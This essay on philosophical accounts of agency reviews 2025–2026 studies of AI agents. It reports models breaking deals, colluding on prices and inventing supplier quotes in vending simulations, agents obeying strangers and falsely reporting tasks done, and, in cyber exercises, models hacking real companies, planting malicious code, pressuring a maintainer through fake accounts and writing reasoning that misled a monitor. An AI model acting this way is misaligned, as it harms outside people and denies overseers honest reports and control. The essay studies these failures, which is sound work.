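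In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), the American philosopher Tyler Burge argues that even a paramecium, a single-celled organism that probably doesn't perceive anything, acts when it swims by beating its cilia. Burge requires that the behaviour belong to the whole organism, come from the organism's own coordinated capacities, and serve a function in its life, such as feeding or escaping. Digestion serves a function but isn't something the whole animal does, and a paramecium carried along by a current isn't doing anything. An organism can meet these requirements without representing a goal, let alone knowing what the goal is for.

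In *Defining Agency*, also from 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for agency. The first is *individuality*, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, as a cell does by making its membrane. The second is *asymmetry*. The system and its surroundings affect each other all the time, but an agent adjusts how they do so. A gliding bird, for example, takes its energy from the air but tilts its own wings. The third is that there must be *norms* by which the activity can succeed or fail, and these must come from the system itself. A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees, but a person chose that temperature. The thermostat will last just as long if the room is cold, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food will die.

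This last condition is stricter than it looks, because it limits agency to things that must keep themselves going. Burge also bases his norms on the needs of living things, but he does not require an agent to produce itself. On both accounts, the wasp is an agent every time she goes back into her burrow, including the fortieth time.

Both accounts also allow an agent to be wrong about nearly everything. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards certain chemicals even when they cannot use them as food. They swim as well as ever, following a signal that usually leads to food, and cannot detect that this time it does not.

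## Do AI agents do the parts well and miss the whole?

An AI agent can usually find out about its situation, unlike a bacterium that swims towards something it can't eat. The agent can reread its instructions, search the web, ask somebody, or start again with a different plan. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 gave agents these opportunities on jobs that lasted for days, or for a simulated year.

### Six days to write a paper

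In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two human-written papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in the data make a model that predicts from tables less accurate, but stays silent when the changes are harmless. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments, and free use of the web.

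The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, wrote literature reviews that impressed the original authors, and got rented machines working again after a missing directory had made them crash repeatedly. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. Of the twelve study coauthors who made predictions beforehand, most had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

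The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the paper on the alarm scored 1.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and ruled them all out within fourteen hours, using small tests on data it had artificially altered. With more than a hundred hours left, it settled on writing a paper arguing that looking inside the model gives no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this leap from a few failures a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods but stopped after five hours because the first method had given some encouraging results.

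Each agent could also ask another copy of the model and outside AI tools to review its drafts. The copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It pointed out that the personality traits were hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case", which was also one of the human reviewer's main objections. The agent responded to such criticisms by adding caveats and claiming less. The most important objection was in a list with many minor ones, and the agent gave them all about the same weight. Dennett's robot R1D1 had a similar problem when it knew the probability of everything that might happen to the wagon.

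### Judgement or execution?

Most of this came from bad judgement. The agents could run tests and collect criticisms, but they were poor at judging whether a test was fair and could not tell which criticisms called for starting over.

The agents also made mistakes in carrying out instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on but later did not follow them. This resembles goal neglect, but most of the people in Duncan's experiments who neglected a rule could still state it afterwards. An agent on a long project may no longer have the rule. When its working text grows too long, the software condenses it, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that instructions got lost this way. If so, the agents were missing information rather than neglecting a rule they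 still had.

The agents didn't do every part well, either. Nguyen asked why one of them had rewritten a rival method from scratch when the original code was publicly available. The other agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it, which comes close to testing the model on its own training. The agents did best on the parts where success or failure shows quickly. A program runs or crashes, much as a needle on a calutron rises or falls, but an experiment too small to settle the question can still run without error. Someone who checked only whether each experiment ran would have found few problems.

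This study has several limitations. It covered only two papers. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Some of the researchers who led the study are, by their own account, known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The original authors had spent months on their questions, so a capable doctoral student might also have failed in six days.

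Still, lack of time or money doesn't explain the result very well. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, just after another bad review. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software. This agent, by contrast, spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one on a larger scale. It did find and use data that had changed in the real world, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

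The agents were also honest and careful by the standards of each experiment. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their helper programs misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

### Minding the shop

Running a business requires an agent to keep track of many small jobs at once, and the money left is a more objective measure of success than a reviewer's opinion. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending machine business for this purpose. *Vending-Bench* (2025), which reports the first results, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost track completely. It thought its orders had arrived before they had, tried to restock the machine with goods that weren't there, looked for a support team that didn't exist, and closed the business after about 18 simulated days. Later it sent an emergency email protesting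 about fees charged "after business termination".

The current edition lasts a full simulated year and adds late deliveries, customers who want refunds and unfair suppliers. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. No person seems to have earned that in the simulation, so the figure is better treated as a rough ceiling than as a human score.

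*AutoVend* (October 2026) is a benchmark in which agents manage a network of vending machines that share a warehouse. Goods earn nothing until someone carries them from the warehouse to a machine, and every visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of rules for controlling stock. Following those rules takes no understanding, so doing worse than them doesn't show that an agent missed the larger situation. It may just have been worse at ordering drinks, or it may have interfered with things it should have left alone, as Nichols thought the physicists did at Oak Ridge.

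Real customers create more varied problems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

A second phase used newer models and went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on that phase, says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end. Some of the improvement came from simple changes around the model that gave Claudius relevant facts when it needed them. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer.

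Claudius still made some odd mistakes. An engineer asked whether it would lock in a price now for a large amount of onions in January. Claudius and a second agent, which Anthropic had installed as Claudius's chief executive, were both ready to sign. They cancelled the deal when another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum.

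Both agents were good at the immediate task, working out terms. They may well have "known" about the onion law too, since it is popular trivia and they were trained on a great deal of text. If so, they were like the cook who had heard both remarks about Mrs Hall, and someone could have helped them by asking whether the contract was legal.

Adding a second agent to check the first did not help much. The second agent, acting as chief executive, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, while refunds tripled. A checker can catch a mistake only if it can see what the first agent missed, and Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots.

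These customers were often trying to trick the shopkeeper, which makes the test harder than most jobs. When Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* use a similar kiosk, the agent bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. With ordinary customers, it might have made a profit.

By 2026 Andon Labs had put AI agents in charge of a real shop and a café. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, and that the café's agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. This may be less of an advance on Claudius and its security guard than it sounds, because Andon Labs itself employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay and legal protection. Luna therefore doesn't need to know the minimum wage, just as the operators at Y-12 didn't need to know the purity of the uranium once technicians had adjusted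 their meters.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

In another version of the simulation, models run competing machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which the models soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then sold below it. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182.

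Opus 5 noted that fixing prices could break American competition law. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it later made similar proposals anyway, such as dividing the products between sellers. It also invented quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers. Across all the runs, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

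Opus 5 evidently had the relevant fact and connected it with what it was doing. It resembles Anscombe's man who knows about the poison and goes on pumping for his wages. Or it may have treated the contest as a game, in which a player can bluff without being confused about honesty. Either way, telling it about the law would not have helped in the way that telling Claudius about the onions did.

### Whose agent is it?

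A shopkeeper knows who the customers are, but many agents now work where several people can give them instructions and only some of those people are entitled to. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own email accounts and files and a shared chat server. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make something go wrong.

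The agents could do some complicated things. One spent several hours setting up an email service, comparing providers, finding the right software and correcting its own mistaken assumptions. But agents also followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, gave away private information, and reported finishing jobs they had not finished. In one case, an agent trying to protect a secret in an email had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email program. It lost its email, possibly without protecting the secret, and did not properly check whether the secret was gone.

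Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy, proposed in 2025 by one of them, Reuth Mirsky, to describe what their agents lacked. They place the agents at level 2, where an agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. At level 3, it can also recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person. The agents seem to have been bad at judging when to ask for help. They asked often, requesting detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act independently, yet went ahead in cases where they should have stopped.

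The eleven case studies can show that a failure happens but not how often, because the people who collected them were looking for failures. The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, refusing for example to help with forged emails or to tamper with data. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The software that ran them was full of bugs, so it would be unfair to blame the models for every failure, though a bug in a scheduling program doesn't explain why an agent obeyed a stranger.

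### Right answers and the wrong picture

These studies all infer what an agent has grasped from what it does over days or weeks. Another approach is to take a single skill that a model performs almost perfectly and ask whether the model has a coherent picture of the subject.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, on simulated orbits until it predicted each planet's next position very accurately. Someone who predicts orbits from Newton's law of gravity can also work out the force on each planet. So the team trained the network a little more, this time to output forces, and then searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law. It also changed when they used a different sample of solar systems, which suggests that the network was not using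 any single law.

They also tested commercial language models by giving them some of the forces and asking for the rest. Any of these models could have stated the law, but they did no better at recovering it.

One objection is that the network didn't need forces to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler gave a coherent description of the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, decades before Newton explained them. Ziming Liu and colleagues followed this up in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), where a similar network learned to fit ellipses after modest changes to its training. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, so that it couldn't fit a curve to a planet's whole history, it developed an internal representation of forces. The original result therefore shows that a network can predict accurately without grasping the law, but it doesn't show that networks of this type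 can't learn to grasp it.

In a companion study, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Vafa and two others argued that exams work for people because a person who answers certain questions correctly almost always understands the concept. (Potemkin villages were supposedly fake façades built to impress Catherine the Great.) To see whether this holds for models, they tested seven of them on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined a concept correctly 94% of the time, but even when they did, they often couldn't use it. GPT-4o, for example, explained a rhyme scheme, filled in a missing word with one that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

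When asked to recognise examples of a concept, the models were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases. The study's best-known figure for this is a 55% failure rate, because it uses a scale where 100% is the error rate of guessing, which is wrong half the time. The models also failed about 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

A more serious criticism is that the argument depends on people being different from the models, but the study did not test people on the same questions. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The models are also old, and most of them answered without reasoning at length first, so we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from the exact rates. The pattern may still hold, though, since Opus 4.8 in the research experiment could state what was wrong with a paper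 when reviewing it but did not fix the problem when writing.

### Strange intelligence

We would expect a person who could run hundreds of experiments on a computer cluster to know that a few hand-picked examples prove very little, because people learn both together. That expectation was wrong for the research agents, and two philosophers think such expectations will often be wrong.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that we can rank all intelligent beings on one scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. There are countless goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so any single score would depend on arbitrary choices. For example, people would rank very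 low on a test made up of tasks like detecting electrical fields in water or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

They call intelligence *familiar* if its strengths and weaknesses follow the usual human pattern, and *strange* if they don't. A strange intelligence may be far better than people in some areas and far worse in others. Even within one area, it may combine a superhuman insight with a mistake that almost no one would make.

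A silly mistake therefore does not by itself show that a capable system lacks general intelligence, and an excellent result on one type of task does not justify assuming that the system will do well on others. For example, people with high IQ scores may also have wider abilities, but a language model can get a high score without them.

Doing the parts well and missing the whole is not strange in itself, since Shallice and Burgess's patients and the crew of flight 401 did it too. The research agents seem strange because of which things they did well and which they did badly. The opposite pattern can be just as strange, as when GPT-4o described the rhyme scheme as a whole but got stuck on one word. So missing the whole overlaps with strange intelligence but isn't a special case of it.

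The concept predicts that a system's abilities will be uneven but not where the gaps will be, so almost any mixture of results would fit it. To help someone decide what to delegate, it also has to predict where the gaps will be. The research experiment suggests that agents are strongest where a result can be checked quickly and weaker where somebody has to judge what the result is worth. Claudius only partly fits this pattern, because it is very easy to check whether a cube is being sold below cost.

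Chilson and Schwitzgebel would also warn against treating "seeing the whole" as one ability that a system either has or lacks. An agent might keep track of a large program very well but be unable to tell whose instructions to follow.

### What is getting better?

Agents now finish much longer jobs, which is the strongest evidence against a general inability to manage the whole. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put that length at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR later reduced its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth, but by May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about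 the most its tasks can measure.

An agent can't finish a job that long just by doing isolated steps well. It has to remember what it has done, notice mistakes and change its plan. But somebody else has already given these tasks a clear goal and a way of checking success. In that respect they are like the tests that frontal patients passed, where the examiner set one problem at a time. Kirgis and colleagues describe the same contrast in models, which have saturated the difficult benchmarks in areas like software engineering and can reproduce published research far better than two years ago, but still haven't mastered a set of trick questions that require them to doubt the premise. An earlier agent from the same research group built an iPhone app and released it without help.

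Some failures may come from the software around the model. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent of this kind as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its records. A bad harness can make a good model look forgetful. Claudius clearly benefited from a better harness, but Anthropic also changed the model, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

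A bug in the research agents' software wiped one agent's working memory 14 times and the other's five, but their papers failed for similar reasons, so the memory loss was not obviously to blame. When Kirgis's team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the harness after some trial runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, one of the faults it was supposed to correct. Better records don't always help either. Epoch AI gave several leading models a notepad to record lessons from a complex board game, but the models played no better after 30 attempts.

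| Failure | Trend with newer models |
|---|---|
| Losing track of what has already happened | Shrinking |
| Selling at a loss | Shrinking, partly because of better tools |
| Reading the literature too superficially | Shrank when the same model reasoned for longer |
| Dropping an idea after a weak test | Seen in both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, trend unknown |
| Misjudging time and money | Seen in both, in opposite directions, trend unknown |
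| Following the wrong person's instructions | Trend unknown |
| Cheating or colluding to make money | Varies from model to model |

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could soon fill in the unknowns in this table. A success would be strong evidence against the view that agents can't judge research.

The last row is less likely to improve just because models become more capable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deception to win. Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often, and Andon Labs found no deception, but it made less money than its predecessors. Opus 5 then did well again, but it invented quotes and broke truces. In this test, at least, the models that did the task best were often the least likely to respect the limits around it.

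## When an AI agent misreads its situation, what has failed?

When Opus 5 invented quotes and broke truces in the vending simulation, it could not hurt anyone outside the simulation. During 2026, other Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations, mostly writing as they did so that they were taking part in an exercise. If they believed that, they were very good at their task but wrong about the most important fact in their situation. It is hard to tell whether they believed it, and Anthropic changed its own account within six weeks.

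### Telling a test from real use

AI researchers use *situational awareness* to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is training it, testing it or using it for real work. Such a model would know that it is a language model, would expect today's date to be later than the end of its training data, and might notice that a request reads like an exam question. Endsley's situation awareness is about the task at hand, such as how high an aircraft is and where it is heading. Simone, Sosa's fighter pilot, could answer all of Endsley's questions about altitude and nearby aircraft without knowing whether she was flying or in a simulator.

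An AI agent often needs to know whether it is in an exercise or the real world, because breaking into a computer is the assigned work in a sealed exercise and a crime outside one. Researchers also worry that a model will correctly recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of material from tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. If given one item of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

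More recently, in an alignment assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic ran simulated hacking exercises that had no solution within the rules. Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and in every one of those runs it had correctly written that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. But a model that called every situation a test would also have been right in these runs, so we also need to see what it says when the situation is real. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards "simulation" when they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

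### The exercises that were not sealed

Anthropic uses *capture-the-flag* exercises to test how well a model can break into computers. The model has to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag, from a target machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), some exercises built by an outside firm had an open internet connection by mistake. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits.

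Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and copied and altered the real company's user records. Mythos 5 put harmful code into a public software library, and fifteen outside systems ran the code before the library removed it. The model then got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut that machine down, and it broke into an unrelated organisation's system while looking for the target.

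In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command did not work, and it then broke into someone else's machine.

In July Anthropic said the incidents happened because the models had mostly held a false belief about their environment. It considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. On this account the models were in much the same position as the calutron operators, who had heard a cover story about gasoline.

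On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to finish a task even when this could do harm. It was most concerned about Mythos 5.

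### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 nearly recognised that it was on the real internet. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, it remarked of one website's defences that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that publishing its code on the real internet would be a real attack and not okay. It then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026. It carried on for about 1,800 more actions without systematically testing whether it was right. When security companies' scanners ran its code, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

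Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the result as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described the result as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and had not raised the question in 27%.

These figures are a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the prompt had told it that it had no internet access, and the copies had not seen the run. Suppose a model reasonably starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. If it then sees something ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, a simulation is still more likely, by about ten to one. A model that has read the prompt can therefore reasonably remain unconvinced by one such clue. But three independent clues of that strength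 would make the real internet more likely by about ten to one, and Mythos 5 saw far more than three. They weren't fully independent, since an elaborate enough simulation would produce all of them. Still, Mythos 5 also looked for money to pay for something its plan required, which, as Anthropic observes, is unlikely to be part of such an exercise.

The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it answered yes nearly 90% of the time. By about the 250th action it did so only 15% of the time, and later almost never, although it had been collecting more evidence all along. The figure jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the model's working text for the second time. These shifts show that its answers did not simply follow the evidence.

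In other experiments, the researchers went back to a chosen point in the run, changed the text in front of the model and let it continue. When they added stronger signs that the situation was real, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The added signs had no significant effect on what it did, and it took an action outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without them.

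They then added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet and was not an imitation. With that line added, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Finally, they inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. Its effect depended on how many turns the model had taken since reading it:

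| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

### Two other ways to go wrong

Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation. When the researchers questioned it at various points in its attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had an arrangement with the company, because it could reach the site from the exercise and the name matched. But when they asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

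In 69% of unaltered replays, Opus 4.7 did something on the company's site, even if it only read pages. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and a prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 resembles Kenneth Nichols at Oak Ridge, who assumed he had the authority to sign contracts. Opus 4.7 was wrong about what it was allowed to do, and it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

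The research model tried harder to find out where it was. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and found evidence that it was, such as genuine security certificates, and evidence that it wasn't, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. A separate copy of the model classified 66% of the same evidence as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model itself.

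Much later the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped, which Anthropic had treated in July as a hopeful sign. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If that rate had held for every further ten actions, it would have had about a 50% chance of stopping within 120. If a model that continues through one set of ten actions tends to continue through the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

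When the researchers wrote into the research model's reasoning that the target was real, it backed off every time. When they told it that it could quit without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where its original target went down. Like the research agents that had to hand in a paper whatever they found, it may have persisted partly because nobody had offered it a way to stop.

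### Did Mythos 5 know?

Mythos 5 may not have known that its targets were real. It may have known separate facts that showed they were real, without connecting them. It may have known they were real and carried on because that knowledge did not affect its actions. Or it may have misreported what it believed.

Ignorance explains why an outright statement that the target was real stopped the original plan, but not why Mythos 5 was no less likely to go ahead in replays where it wrote that the target might be real. A hunter who shoots into a rustling bush because he thinks a deer is probably behind it doesn't know that a person is there, but that doesn't excuse him. If Mythos 5 was only unsure whether the target was real, it was both ignorant in this sense and reckless.

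The best evidence that Mythos 5 knew piecemeal is that its copies recognised 79% of the results as real. But a single question was enough to make the cook connect the two remarks about Mrs Hall, and questions did little for Mythos 5. Whenever it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 1 or 2% when challenged. It was more like the cook who misread the order slip, because it had an answer ready that allowed the work to go on.

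A separate incident is further evidence of this. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project on GitHub, using fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model's reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". The model was right about both the year and the website, but then concluded that the developers were part of the test.

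A model can accept that a website is real but deny that the people on it are, or accept both, as Opus 4.7 did, and assume that it has permission, so evidence against one excuse still leaves it the others. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the incorrect justifications Mythos 5 gave AISI never implied that the targets were real. An honestly confused agent would probably also make some mistakes that implied the targets were real, though one that started out nearly certain it was in a simulation might not.

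AISI's work is also the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had knowledge that failed to steer it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked in simulated situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This resembles goal neglect, but the evidence is ambiguous because, according to The Indian Express, the researchers either asked the question or let the model continue. The model had not just answered the question in the replays where it attacked, and asking may have activated knowledge that otherwise had no influence. The fading reminder in Anthropic's experiment is ambiguous for a similar reason. Showing that it was goal neglect would require asking Mythos 5 to state the rule after breaking it.

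How far the model has got also seems to matter. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, the share in which the model attacked fell from 83% to 13% when researchers wrote a warning about harm to real people into its notes before the attack. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum, and it resembles the plan continuation that Orasanu found in airline crews. But AISI found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not lower its attack rate. The two results would be easier to reconcile if AISI gave the model this information when its plan was well advanced.

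The evidence that Mythos 5 misreported what it took to be true is weaker. Anthropic found that the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private notes, and in 13% otherwise. The company used tools that turn a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment was real. The descriptions sometimes contain fabrications, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive. The company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

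Mythos 5 may also have had no settled belief to hide. Its answers changed with the wording of the question, the stage of the run and when the software had last condensed its text. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Whatever Mythos 5 believed, its written reasoning was misleading. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of its actions as dangerous when it could read the reasoning, and about half when the researchers removed the reasoning.

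All these experiments have limits. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to classify the answers, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. The replays began partway through runs that already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Most of the figures for Mythos 5 come from one run, and Anthropic was judging its own model. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to its transcripts and employees. METR does not seem to have published any findings on these incidents by early November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 5 November report on Anthropic as a separate study of how far AI is accelerating the company's research.

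No single interpretation fits the whole of Mythos 5's run, perhaps because its condition changed along the way. It was reckless when it settled on its plan, because it could say that real people might suffer and still went ahead on a weak argument. A thousand actions later, it may really have believed the internet was a simulation, since that claim appeared repeatedly in its working text. But it had written most of that text itself, so even then it was partly responsible for its ignorance.

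### Better behaviour or better guessing?

Newer models did better in the simulated exercises. Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic partly credits training on impossible tasks, where a model earns its reward only by accepting that it has failed. The company had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5 but left them out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls that a mistake.

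The newer models might instead have behaved better because they recognized that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or training explains the improvement. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. That counts against test awareness as the explanation, unless they had suspicions that they did not write down.

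## Does missing the situation count against calling an AI system an agent?

The label "AI agent" doesn't settle whether anything is an agent in the philosophical sense. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a symposium report, AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has subjective experience or moral responsibility. A sceptic might use the failures of AI agents to argue that the label is wrong:

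1. To be an agent, a thing has to grasp what it is doing.
2. AI systems perform sub-tasks without grasping what they are doing.
3. So AI systems are not agents.

The argument depends on what "grasp what it is doing" means. If it means grasping the wider situation, many AI systems don't grasp it, but neither did Gladys Evans at her control panel, the innocent man at the pump or the pilots of flight 401, and they were all agents.

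If an agent only has to know some description of what it is doing, the man at the pump qualifies, because he knows that he is pumping. But then the failures of AI agents no longer support the sceptic. When Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, sold metal cubes at a loss, it could state which cube it was selling, to whom and for how much. It missed that the sale made no business sense, which is a fact about the larger situation. The sceptic's argument looks strong only if "what it is doing" changes meaning partway through.

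A sceptic might answer that Claudius didn't understand even the words "cube" and "sell". John Searle argued in 1980 that a man who follows an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters could give sensible answers in Chinese without understanding any of it. Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency* how this becomes an objection to artificial agency: agents act for reasons, and nothing can have reasons without some understanding. That objection is serious, but it has nothing to do with missing the situation, because it would apply equally to a system that ran a shop perfectly for years.

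Wong suggests a reply based on the simplest kinds of action. If Tyler Burge is right that a paramecium acts when it swims, some actions need neither reasons nor a mind. To include the paramecium, we would have to weaken "grasp" again to mean only responding to whatever affects success at the task, which a program that fixes software bugs also does.

### Could it have grasped the situation?

Wong distinguishes two problems. The *problem of action* is whether a behaviour is something an agent does or something that happens to it, as when a doctor taps someone's knee and the leg kicks. The *problem of agenthood* is whether a thing can act at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the problem of action because they had in mind healthy adults, whose ability to act nobody doubted. With an AI system, we have to settle agenthood first.

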